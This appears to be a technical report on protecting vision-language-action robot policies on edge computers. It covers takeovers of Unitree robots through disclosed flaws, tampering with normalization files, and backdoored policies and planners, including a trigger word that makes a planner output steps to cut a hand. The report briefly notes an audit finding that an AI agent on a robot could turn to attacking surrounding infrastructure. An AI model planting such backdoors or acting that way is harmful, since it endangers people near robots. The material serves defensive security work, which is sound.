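# Securing vision-language-action robot policies on edge hardware against tampering and impersonation

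## Robot policies, edge computers and the attackers they face

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images, a robot's joint state and a language instruction to motor commands. For example, a robot told to put a red cube in a box uses the policy to work out its joint movements from camera images, without a hand-written program for cubes or boxes. Large VLA policies need a desktop graphics card or a data centre, but smaller ones fit on an edge computer embedded in the robot. This computer is usually a single chip containing a processor and an accelerator, with memory beside it.

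An attacker who gains control of software or memory on the robot while it is running has achieved a runtime compromise. Replacing the approved policy, or part of it, without authorization is model substitution. The third danger is impersonation, in which a robot's owner or its software accepts a device, program or person as a robot, operator or policy server that it is not. (A policy server is a computer that runs the policy and sends the resulting commands to the robot.)

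### One control cycle

The running example is a desktop arm that Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues used for experiments with hardware faults (*FATCAT*, 2026). The arm is an SO-101, an open-source design with six joints, including the gripper. Its edge computer is Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, whose processor and graphics chip (GPU) share 8 GB of memory. The policy is SmolVLA, which Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues designed for cheap hardware (*SmolVLA*, 2025).

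A cycle starts with images from two USB cameras and the current positions of the servos, the small motors in the joints. SmolVLA's vision encoder turns each image into 64 tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process as it does words. A 16-layer language model combines them with the instruction's tokens and one token for the servo positions. Its intermediate results go to a smaller network, the action expert, which starts with random noise as a draft movement *x* and refines it in ten steps. At each step the expert computes a correction *v*, and the software replaces *x* with *x* − 0.1*v*. The result is an action chunk, a short sequence of future motor commands produced in one inference. Here it holds 50 target positions for each of the six joints. Horvath and colleagues measured 60.9 ms for the vision encoder, 9.0 ms for the language model and 42.6 ms for the action expert,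 or 112.5 ms in all.

The arm takes much longer to execute a chunk than the GPU takes to compute it. The control loop runs at 30 Hz, so the servos receive new positions about every 33 ms, and a full chunk covers 1.7 seconds of movement. The software requests a new chunk when 30 actions remain in the current one, which happens every 19 ticks of the loop, and blends the two where they overlap. Each inference therefore steers the arm for roughly 0.6 seconds. A corrupted inference spoils about that much movement, but corrupted weights can spoil every chunk until someone reloads the policy.

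The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a network learns in training. According to Shukor and colleagues, SmolVLA has 450 million of them, including about 100 million in the action expert. The example robot stores each as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the weights take up 900 MB, a little over a tenth of the board's memory. Published files are close to this size. The official repository, Hugging Face's *smolvla_base*, totals 915 MB, including an 8 MB illustration, and a version for the same type of arm by the user rtsmc, *smolvla_box_in_bin_so101_test*, has a 907 MB weight file. The running program needs more memory. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured a peak of 2,031 MiB for SmolVLA on an 8 GB Orin Nano, using a method that misses some of the GPU's memory use.

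### Where the policy sits in the machine

The weights pass through several parts of the computer before the robot first moves, and someone could alter them in each. They are stored with the operating system and the policy's configuration files, on an NVMe drive in the example robot. At start-up, the inference software copies them into main memory, where they stay until the program stops. The accelerator, here the GPU, rereads each layer's weights from main memory at every inference. The operating system, Ubuntu Linux with Nvidia's drivers, controls which programs may access the drive, the memory and the GPU, so anyone with administrator rights has close to full control of the policy.

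Commands travel outward through middleware, software that passes messages between a robot's programs and devices. The SO-101 uses the open-source library LeRobot for this, while many other robots use ROS 2. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups middleware with the operating system, drivers and communication buses as the layer between the algorithms and the hardware. The motor controller comes last. On the SO-101, it sits in each servo and drives the joint to the position that arrives over a USB serial link. This target position is just a number, and it looks the same whether the approved policy, a corrupted one or some other program produced it.

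The files around the weights also need protection. In the format that Nguyen and colleagues use, the weight file also carries normalization statistics, constants that convert between the network's numbers and the robot's units. Even a small error outside the weights can make a policy fail. Their software for SmolVLA at first computed the positions of image patches at a different numerical precision from the original, and the policy put a simulated soup container in a basket in 2 of 10 attempts. With the precision matched, it succeeded in 9. The discrepancy was large enough to reverse the gripper command. This was a bug, not an attack, but the weights were the same in both runs, so checking only the weights would not have detected the problem.

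### Why the policy runs on the robot, and how fast

Robot policies run locally mainly because network connections can be slow or unavailable. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth and latency among eight barriers to deployment, and cites Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls two-handed manipulation without a connection. Digital Futures' *EdgeWise*, a Swedish research project, targets places such as disaster zones and underground mines, where a policy that depends on the cloud is of little use. When Nguyen and colleagues controlled an industrial UR10e arm from four computers, the network accounted for about 161 ms of the delay on two of them.

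Memory limits which policies can run on a robot's onboard computer. Grover and colleagues report that OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters, needs about 14 GB at 16-bit precision. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, two versions of Nvidia's GR00T policy ran out of memory on the Orin Nano.

*LiteVLA-Edge* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known figure for a very small policy, a mean of 150.5 ms per inference, or about 6.6 inferences a second, for a model with 256 million parameters and 4-bit weights. The paper's text gives the computer as a Jetson AGX Orin with 64 GB, a larger board than the Orin Nano, but one of its results tables lists an Orin NX. The researchers simulated the control loop by feeding in images one after another, so the figure is evidence about timing but not about task success. Each inference yields one motion decision, whereas each inference on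 the example robot yields 50 actions.

| Policy | Computer | Time per inference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 450 million parameters, 16-bit | Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | 112.5 ms | Horvath and colleagues |
| SmolVLA, portable C++ software | Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | 353–457 ms (medians) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| LiteVLA-Edge, 256 million parameters, 4-bit | Jetson AGX Orin (Orin NX in one table) | 150.5 ms (mean) | Williams and colleagues |
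| GR00T N1.6 | Jetson AGX Orin | about 470 ms | Nguyen and colleagues |

The same policy on the same type of board runs three to four times faster in the first row than in the second, probably because Horvath and colleagues prepared the network specifically for Nvidia's TensorRT, while Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program that also runs on Apple and Intel hardware. The gap matters for security because any check during operation has to fit into the time left after inference. With a new chunk due every 633 ms, inference takes up 18% of the interval in the fast case and 56 to 72% in the slow one.

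Some robots will still use a remote computer. Shukor and colleagues split their control software into a robot client, which handles cameras and motors, and a policy server, which may run on a more powerful machine elsewhere. This avoids the memory limit but adds a network link, so the robot has to verify the server's identity.

### What there is to protect

Integrity means that nobody has made unauthorized changes to the policy, its configuration or the commands on their way to the motors. Authenticity means that each of these comes from its supposed source, for example that an instruction comes from the operator. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the weights, the camera images or the secret keys. Availability means that action chunks arrive when the robot needs them.

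Integrity matters a great deal when the output is motion, because errors can compound. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a small error in one action changes the next observation, which can lead to a larger error in the next action, and that no later correction can undo a collision or a dropped object. Feng and colleagues note that engineers traditionally use *safety* for random faults and *security* for deliberate attacks, but on a robot the two often lead to the same physical accident.

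The case for availability is less simple. The arm in the example keeps moving through its queue while the GPU computes the next chunk. Shukor and colleagues derive the condition under which the queue never runs dry:

*g* ≥ (*L* / Δ*t*) / *n*

Here *g* is the fraction of the chunk that remains when the software requests a new one, *L* the average inference time, Δ*t* the time between actions and *n* the length of the chunk. The example robot needs a *g* of at least (112.5 / 33.3) / 50, or about 0.07, and uses 0.6, so an attacker would have to slow inference roughly ninefold, to one second, before the arm ran out of commands.

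What happens then depends on whether the robot waits or keeps going. Nguyen and colleagues added delays of up to two seconds to a two-armed robot that stops between chunks, and it still succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts at every setting, though little in the scenes moved by itself. Acting on old images is much worse. In simulation, SmolVLA succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it took new images after every 16 actions, but in 19 of 50 when it executed all 50 actions before taking new images. So for a tabletop arm that pauses, a loss of availability mostly delays the task. It becomes dangerous when the robot carries on with an outdated plan, or when it cannot safely pause at all, as with a machine that must balance or brake.

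Confidentiality matters less here, partly because SmolVLA's weights are public. It still matters for camera images, privately trained versions and, above all, keys. Someone with a copy of the weights can also take their time searching for the most damaging change, as Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker would do with an open model.

A handful of tools protect these properties:

- A hash is a short number computed from a file (32 bytes with the common SHA-256 method, even for 900 MB of weights) that in practice changes whenever anything in the file changes.
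- A private key is a secret number that one party keeps, and the matching public key is a number that anyone may hold.
- A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a file's hash, and that anyone can check with the public key.
- A root of trust is the unchangeable code and keys in the chip on which all later checks depend.
- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the system whose memory the main operating system cannot read or change, by hardware enforcement.

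Hashes and signatures protect integrity and authenticity, and a TEE can add confidentiality, but none of them keeps a robot running. If a signature check fails, the policy does not load, so an attacker who only wants the robot to stop may need to corrupt only a single byte. Boards also differ in how many of these protections they support.

### Five attackers

Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker crosses, because a poisoned model, a forged message or a tampered controller can all cause the same dangerous movement. Attackers can be sorted by their access to the robot for the same reason.

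A network attacker can reach the robot or its policy server over the internet or a local network. An attacker within radio range can use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which may expose setup functions that the robot does not offer over the internet. A supply-chain attacker alters a model, software library or component before it reaches the robot. SmolVLA has a long supply chain. Shukor and colleagues trained it on 481 datasets contributed by members of the public, and a single line of Python can download a derived version such as ashley77's *SmolVLA HSR V1*. Nothing suggests a problem with that version, but a harmful model could be downloaded as easily. Such a model might contain a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into it that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears.

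An attacker with minutes of physical access could be a maintenance worker or a visitor left alone with the machine. This attacker can reach the ports, the drive and the circuit board, and Horvath and colleagues showed that a magnetic pulse over the board can corrupt the policy in memory. The robot's owner has unlimited time and the administrator password, but is an attacker only from the point of view of someone else, such as a developer who wants the weights to stay secret or a client who needs to know that the robot runs the approved policy.

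| Attacker | Runtime compromise | Model substitution | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the network | Through a flaw in a service that the robot or policy server exposes | After a takeover, or through a weak update channel | Poses as operator or policy server where the link lacks authentication |
| Within radio range | Through a flaw in a wireless setup or control function | Usually only after a takeover | Poses as the owner's phone, a remote control or a Wi-Fi access point |
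| In the supply chain | Through a malicious library or firmware | The most direct route: a swapped or backdoored model | Copies or plants keys during manufacture |
| Minutes of physical access | Through a port or debug connection, or a fault in memory | Exchanges or rewrites an unprotected drive | Copies keys from unprotected storage |
| The robot's owner | Already has full control of the operating system | Installs any model, unless the hardware refuses it | Makes the robot report software or an identity that it does not have |

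The attacks in the columns differ in how long their damage lasts. Restarting the robot may remove a runtime compromise, but not a substituted model on the drive. Impersonating an operator or a policy server may require no change to the robot. One attack can also lead to another, because an attacker with administrator rights can usually replace the model and copy any key that the operating system can read.

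Researchers have studied some of these routes more than others. Liu and colleagues found that 58 records of attacks up to August 2026 concentrated on perception and on the interfaces that turn model output into actions, while comparatively few covered middleware and networks. They add that such counts measure research attention, not how often attacks occur.

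## Taking over the robot's operating system

The administrator account on a Linux computer such as the Orin Nano is called root. An attacker with root access on the example arm could interfere with the weights, the camera images, the action chunks or the link to the motors.

If the attacker alters the weights in memory, the file on the drive stays the same, so rechecking its hash would not reveal the change. But producing a particular behaviour this way is hard. No single one of SmolVLA's 450 million weights makes the gripper close, and careless changes would probably just make the arm useless. The attacker needs either a second set of weights trained for the purpose or a search for damaging changes like the one Horvath and colleagues assume.

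The attacker's program can edit the camera images without changing the weights. If it moves the red cube a few centimetres to the left in both pictures, the approved policy computes a sensible movement to the wrong place. At the example robot's inference rate, the program would have to alter only about three images a second.

Action chunks are easier to tamper with than the policy's weights. A chunk is 300 numbers, or 1,200 bytes at four bytes each, while the weights take up 900 MB. The attacker needs to know which number moves which joint, but doesn't need to understand machine learning. An attacker with root access can also bypass the policy by opening the USB serial link and sending target positions directly to the servos. Careful training and testing of the policy have no effect on these commands. Speed or position limits in software on the same computer don't stop them either, because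 the attacker can use root access to switch those limits off.

Whether an attacker with root access tampers with the policy would depend on their aim. Someone who wants to break something has no reason to attack the neural network, but someone who wants sabotage to look like an ordinary mistake by the policy can alter its weights or the images it receives. The attacker can also delete or rewrite the robot's logs, so the owner may have trouble telling sabotage from a mistake.

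### Flaws in Unitree robots, 2025 to early 2026

Much of the public evidence on takeovers concerns Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of robot dogs and humanoids. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew. The attacker had to be in range of Bluetooth Low Energy, the short-range radio link owners use to enter their Wi-Fi settings. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, traces the problem to the four models' shared firmware, which could execute a command hidden in those settings. The researchers said an infected robot could find and infect others by itself. On 29 September Unitree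 announced it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

A team led by the roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches audited the G1 in 2025 and considered what an attacker could do after taking it over. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the team found the robot sending data about its state to outside servers every five minutes without informing the operator. The team also found that an AI agent installed on the robot could move from exploring its surroundings to attacking the infrastructure around it. A hijacked robot's motors are dangerous, and the robot also gives the attacker a computer with cameras and microphones inside the owner's network.

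In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme (2026) describes how he and Ruikai Peng found a way to run their own code as root on a Go2 two days after receiving it on 24 October 2025. The Go2's middleware uses DDS, a messaging standard that ROS 2 also builds on. The robot did not check who was sending messages, so any device on the same network could submit a program to it. According to VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE*, the robot ran this program as root when someone pressed a button on the handheld controller, and the program stayed assigned to that button after a restart. This flaw is listed as CVE-2026-27509.

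Unitree asked the two researchers to repeat the test on newer firmware, where it failed because the robot no longer exposed the message channels they had used. The newer firmware still contained the faulty code, however, and the researchers reached it the same day through action blocks stored in the owner's phone app (CVE-2026-27510).

Unitree released patches in firmware V1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and began to vet the programs that users upload to its marketplace. However, Laflamme expects CVE-2026-27509 to remain in the EDU version of the Go2, because that version is meant for research and education, and customers program it themselves. EDU robots are also the ones most likely to have a VLA policy installed.

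### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026 Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, a report on two flaws in the G1 EDU. Both give root access to a computer that Unitree calls the Locomotion PC. According to Xakep, a Russian security magazine, this computer controls the camera, the speaker and the motors. A customer's VLA policy might run on a different computer in the robot, but its commands would still have to pass through the Locomotion PC. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes about three months of work on a humanoid that costs $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

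To exploit CVE-2026-76639, an attacker must connect to the robot by Ethernet cable or through its own Wi-Fi access point (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*). VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* attributes the vulnerability to three weaknesses. A bridge passed messages from the network into the middleware without authentication, any program on the robot could read a fixed secret key, and an upload function for the robot's chatbot did not restrict where it saved files. Another service then ran the uploaded files as root.

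In CVE-2026-76640, any device within Bluetooth range could ask the robot for an encrypted copy of its secret key. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the copy, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup functions and then exploit a memory error in the setup software to gain root access.

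Linux loads programs at random memory addresses, which makes such errors harder to exploit. Laflamme got around this by using CVE-2026-76639 to find the addresses. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the severity of the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7 out of 10, below the 8.5 for the Go2's middleware flaw, largely because the attack is more complicated.

Xakep reports that the flaws affect robots with hardware revision V1.0 and firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and that Laflamme reproduced them on four such robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) is more cautious about the firmware versions between 1.4.5 and 1.5.2, and adds that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

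Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range. He tested this with two robots in one room, so the result is weak evidence of how far the attack would spread among dozens of robots in a warehouse. Paganini quotes him as saying that an attacker with root access could, among other things, replace the robot's image-recognition models or plant backdoors in them, tamper with perception and movement, and disable collision detection.

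Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before the report came out. This stopped the demonstrated attack, including the spread between robots, without any action by owners. The check did not repair the robots themselves. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could still use an account linked to the target robot, or key material obtained earlier. The day after the report came out, no firmware version was known to contain the remaining fixes. According to Laflamme in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 2026), Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it.

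### Why the same faults recur

Three causes recur in these cases. The most basic is middleware that accepts commands from any sender. Engineers often treat a robot's internal network as private, but a Wi-Fi access point or a bridge to the internet can give outsiders access. The problem extends beyond Unitree. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open the control system without logging in, watch through the cameras and steer the robot, all without root access. Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE knew of no fix when it published its advisory.

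Keys that unlock too much are another cause. On the G1 EDU, a single key protected both the Bluetooth functions and the setup of remote connections. Piacente makes a related point about the 2025 audit: because the keys and mechanisms were fixed, a flaw found in one robot worked on others. Shark's robot vacuums had individual certificates, but each came with permissions so broad that a researcher could use one vacuum's certificate to control another. He tested this on two vacuums of his own, and the manufacturer fixed it in its cloud service. (Stolen credentials also make impersonation possible.)

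The third cause is that too many programs run as root. A chatbot needs to store documents and a setup program needs to save a Wi-Fi password, but neither needs control of the motors. In the Unitree cases, a mistake in a minor function gave attackers control of the whole computer because the faulty program, or another that it could trigger, ran as root.

A new database suggests that these routes are common. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, collects publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. In its first analysis, summarised by Modern Robotics & A.I., the group found that an attacker could exploit 897 of 1,134 flaws over a network or from nearby, while only 8 required touching the hardware. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 needed neither a login nor any action by the user. Researchers may look less often at attacks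 that require opening the robot, so the true share of physical flaws could be higher.

An attacker can also target the software that serves a policy. A separate policy server, as in the design by Shukor and colleagues, has to accept and unpack messages from the network. Some data formats, including Python's widely used pickle, can carry executable code. If the server unpacks pickle messages from unknown senders, any of them could run code with the server's privileges. The attacker would then control every action chunk the server returns, possibly to several robots at once, without breaking into any of them.

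### Ordinary repairs

Most of these faults have well-known remedies that need no special hardware. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the rights its task requires. The inference software on the example arm needs to read the weight file, the cameras and the servo positions, and to use the GPU, but it does not need to change the weight file or install software. A Wi-Fi setup program needs some administrator rights, but developers can limit those rights to a small helper program that accepts only a network name and a password.

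Process separation goes further by dividing the robot's software into programs that cannot access each other's memory. On the example arm, one program could read the cameras, another run the policy and a third send commands to the servos, with only the third allowed to open the serial link. An attacker who took over the camera program could then falsify images but not rewrite the policy's weights or command the servos directly. The separation should add little delay, since the programs would have to exchange two images and 300 numbers per inference and the example robot has about 520 ms to spare each time.

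Separation has two limits. An attacker who takes over the policy program can still send harmful commands through the permitted channel, unless something downstream rejects them. The operating system's kernel, which keeps the programs apart, also has flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used its Claude models to find more than a hundred bugs in a Linux kernel verifier that checks small add-on programs before the kernel runs them. An attacker who gets from an ordinary program into the kernel has root access, so protecting the policy then requires isolating it from the operating system itself, for example in a TEE.

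Manufacturers should also close debug ports, the connectors and network logins that engineers use to inspect a robot during development. This is harder to apply to research robots, because customers buy them to get access to their internal systems. Laflamme and Peng began by installing an older Go2 firmware with a known way in, using tools from a community of enthusiasts. That helped them find and report new flaws, but a visitor left alone with the robot for a few minutes might get in the same way.

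Prompt updates matter because attackers can learn where to look from published reports. But updates help only if the manufacturer has repaired the fault, and the Robotic Hacking Community could confirm a fix for only 127 of its 255 robot flaws, compared with 90% of those in AI software. Piacente passes on the auditors' advice to keep robots without a fix off critical networks and limit their permissions. A separate network would have made the Go2's middleware harder to reach, but it would not have kept out someone with a Bluetooth device in the same room, so owners should also switch Bluetooth off after setup if the robot allows it.

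### Attacks that secure boot would not have stopped

The auditors also recommended signed firmware. In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next before running it. This would not have prevented any of the following takeovers, because each exploited the manufacturer's genuine software.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What ran the attacker's code | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
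| CVE-2025-35027, several Unitree models | Bluetooth range | The robot's Wi-Fi setup software | Unitree reported most of the 2025 flaws fixed by 29 September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27509, Go2 | Access to the same network, and a button press by the user | The robot's programming service | V1.1.13, but probably not for EDU robots |
| CVE-2026-27510, Go2 | Access to the phone app's stored data, and a button press | The same programming service | V1.1.13 |
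| CVE-2026-76639, G1 EDU | Ethernet or the robot's Wi-Fi | A service for running scripts | Reportedly firmware 1.5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-76640, G1 EDU | Bluetooth range and, until July 2026, any Unitree account | The Bluetooth setup software | Cloud ownership check, and reportedly firmware 1.5.5.0 |

A program with a valid signature can still contain a memory error or accept commands from unauthorized users, and an attacker could repeat the attack after a restart. On the Go2, the attacker did not need to repeat it, because the robot had saved the attacker's program as if it were the user's own. Secure boot typically checks the system software but not programs that users add later.

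*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes a fixed key in Unitree's update files. An attacker who had this key and could interfere with the delivery of updates could install altered software on robots in the field. Secure boot could help against such forged updates by refusing to start the altered system, provided that its signatures depend on a private key that never leaves the manufacturer.

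## Replacing the policy model or hiding a backdoor in it

Secure boot typically covers the system software, whereas a robot's policy is usually a set of data files that someone downloads later. An attacker who can change those files, or influence what goes into them, doesn't need to take over the operating system. The example arm could end up with a harmful policy in four ways:

- A different model: someone replaces SmolVLA's files with those of another policy.
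- An old version: someone reinstalls a genuine earlier release that has a known flaw.
- An altered model: someone changes some of the weights, or adds or changes an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that fits a large model to a particular task.
- A poisoned release: the publisher's official model contains a backdoor because someone tampered with its training.

Reinstalling an old version of a policy or the software around it can bring back faults that the publisher has fixed. For example, an attacker who reinstalled the SmolVLA software from before Nguyen and colleagues corrected its numerical precision would make the robot fail at most of its tasks.

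A poisoned release is the hardest of the four to deal with because nobody replaces anything on the robot. Liu and colleagues classify every backdoor introduced during training as a supply-chain attack, even if the trigger is a spoken word or an object in front of the camera.

### Files that matter as much as the weights

The weights are only one part of a working policy. An attacker could leave them alone and change one of these files instead:

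| File | What a wrong version could do |
|---|---|
| Action normalization statistics | Make every movement too large, too small or reversed |
| Camera calibration | Shift the positions that a robot calculates from its images, so that it reaches beside the object |
| Tokenizer, which converts words into numbers | Give the network "blue" when the operator said "red" |
| Configuration | Swap the two cameras, or make the arm act too long on old images |
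| Compiled inference engine | Run different weights from those in the weight file |

The configuration sets, for example, how many actions the arm executes before taking new images. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, that number alone determined whether SmolVLA usually succeeded or usually failed.

The compiled engine is easy to overlook. TensorRT, which Horvath and colleagues used, compiles a network into an engine for a particular type of GPU. The engine normally contains its own copy of the weights, so the robot may never read the original weight file again. Checking that file's hash would then not detect tampering with the engine that controls the arm.

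With the normalization statistics, changing a single number is enough. The software converts each network output *z* into a joint position *q*:

*q* = *μ* + *σz*

Here *μ* is the joint's average position in the training data and *σ* is the standard deviation of those positions, which measures their spread. Suppose the shoulder has a *μ* of 0° and a *σ* of 20°. If the network outputs 0.50 and then 0.55, the servo receives targets of 10° and, 33 ms later, 11°. If someone changes *σ* to 40°, the same outputs produce targets of 20° and 22°. The difference between two targets is *σ*(*z*₂ − *z*₁), so doubling *σ* doubles every commanded movement. In this example, the shoulder's speed doubles from 30 to 60 degrees a second, which quadruples the arm's kinetic energy.

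Doing this to all six joints takes six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. If the statistics are in a separate file, the hash of the weight file stays the same. The arm follows the exaggerated chunk for roughly 0.6 seconds before the policy receives new images, which may let it partly correct the error.

### MuTRAP: a backdoor in an add-on

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) hides a backdoor in a small add-on and leaves the main model untouched. Its target is not a VLA policy but a task planner, a language model that turns an instruction such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. After the work was presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, described it as an attack on a humanoid, which is broader than what the paper covers.

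In this design, many robots share one large language model on a server. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a set of 64 learned vectors that the software combines with every instruction to adapt the model to that robot's work. The researchers tampered only with these vectors, so an owner who checked only the main model would find nothing wrong. For Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, the soft prompt has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 7 billion in the main model.

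The attacker either supplies the training data for the soft prompt or controls its training. Al Nahian and colleagues started with 5,000 examples of household tasks. For each trigger word, they took 10% of the data, added the word to the instruction and paired the instruction with a harmful plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. One trigger was the made-up word "herical".

The researchers tried two triggers on each of seven language models, from GPT2-Large to Llama-3.1-8B. With a trigger present, the models produced 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps, and without one, their plans were 99.4% to 100% free of them. A plan without harmful steps may still fail at the robot's job, so the researchers also ran six tasks in a household simulator with five of the models. Average success rose slightly after the attack for all five, for example from 68.8% to 70.7% for Llama-2-7B. Results on individual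 tasks changed much more. Llama-2-7B's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer but rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. An owner would have trouble telling these changes from the ordinary effects of retraining.

The test on a real robot was a single demonstration with a UR5e arm on a Segway base. Told to "serve apple herical", the robot put an apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and moved to cut a toy hand. The paper gives no success rate, so the demonstration is evidence that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it doesn't show how reliably. Koetsier's near-100% success rate "across various robot models" refers to the seven language models.

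### Backdoors in VLA policies

A person can read a planner's harmful steps, but a VLA policy produces only joint movements. A backdoor in the policy has to keep working as each movement changes what the cameras see.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked five policies on a real SO-101 arm, including SmolVLA, so their results apply directly to the example robot. The trigger was a small change to the joint angles of the arm's starting posture, which requires no suspicious object in the scene. They poisoned 10% of the training demonstrations, or ten for a task with 100 demonstrations, by pairing the trigger posture with the reverse of the correct movements.

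SmolVLA then failed in 89.5 to 92.3% of trials that began in the trigger posture. From a normal posture, its success rate was only 1.8 to 3.2 percentage points lower than before. The failure rate from the trigger posture may include failures the backdoor didn't cause, but the clean policy failed in only 7 to 11% of normal trials. The attacker needs to get data into the training set and later set the arm's posture, as a maintenance technician could.

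Owners often train a downloaded policy further on demonstrations from their own robot. This fine-tuning tends to erase backdoors. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for backdoors that would survive it. They found that fine-tuning changed a policy's vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions, so they put the backdoor in those more stable parts and used objects such as a blue mug as the trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the attack on OpenVLA still had a 95.3% success rate in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model.

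On a real Franka arm, the attack success rate was 79.8%, but the robot succeeded in only 28.3% of attempts even without the trigger, and in about 5% with it. The attack success rate is the relative drop in task success, minus a deduction for any harm to normal performance, so a fall of about 23 points becomes 79.8%.

| Study | What the attacker poisons | Trigger | Attack success | Normal task success, clean and attacked |
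|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Nahian and colleagues, simulation | Add-on to a language planner | Made-up word | 97.3–100% of harmful steps | 37.4–68.8% and 44.5–70.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, SmolVLA on a real SO-101 | 10% of demonstrations | Starting posture | 89.5–92.3% | 89.1–93.2% and 86.6–91.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA in simulation | Model before release | Object in view | 95.3% | 96.4% and 95.0% |
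| Zhou and colleagues, real Franka arm | Model before release | Object in view | 79.8% | 29.3% and 28.3% |

The robot simply fails in the studies by Guo and Zhou, but other researchers try to make it do something specific. *AttackVLA* (2025) uses an object and a phrase together to trigger a long sequence of movements that the attacker has chosen, both in simulation and on real robots. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes text triggers that each cause a particular kind of failure.

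*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports targeted backdoors in four policies with only 1% of the data poisoned. The method trains normal and malicious behaviour separately and then merges them, so the attacker must control the training. Adding a few bad demonstrations to a public dataset would not be enough, although it might be for the attack by Guo and colleagues.

### Signing every file

The basic defence is for publishers to sign what they release. A signature on the weight file alone could miss a doubled normalization scale, so the publisher should sign a manifest, which lists every file in the package with its hash, along with the model's name, version number and the type of robot it fits. The robot checks the manifest's signature, recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the list. It should refuse the package if a hash differs, a file is missing or there is an extra file.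 At 32 bytes per hash, a manifest for a dozen files takes a few kilobytes at most.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) get the same coverage in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* by packing all the files into one archive and signing its hash. A manifest also lets the robot identify which file has changed.

Some files cannot come from the publisher. Camera calibration is specific to each robot, the installer may compile the inference engine on the robot's GPU, and an owner who fine-tunes the policy creates new weights. Whoever makes these files has to list them in a second manifest and sign it.

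The robot must check signatures before it loads anything, because some model files can run code. PyTorch's own weight files use pickle, the format that also makes messages from unknown senders dangerous to a policy server. Pickle stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can include function calls. A malicious file can therefore run a program as soon as the inference software opens it, with the same permissions as that software. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict what these files can do by default. The safetensors format avoids the problem more thoroughly because it stores only the numbers and how to arrange them. A safe weight format is not enough, though, because some models come with their own Python code, and a compiled inference engine is itself a program for the GPU.

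Qin and colleagues tested signature checks on packages of robot skills. They ran 1,000 trials of each of five attacks against an installer, the program that decides whether to accept a package. The installer refused every package with a forged signature, every package modified after signing, and every package from a publisher that was unknown or that the operator had removed. It would therefore reject a different model from an unknown publisher and an altered version of the approved model.

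These results hold only in strict mode. By default, the installer warns about packages that are unsigned or from unknown publishers but installs them anyway. An operator who keeps this default is still protected against altered packages, but not against someone replacing the model with a different one.

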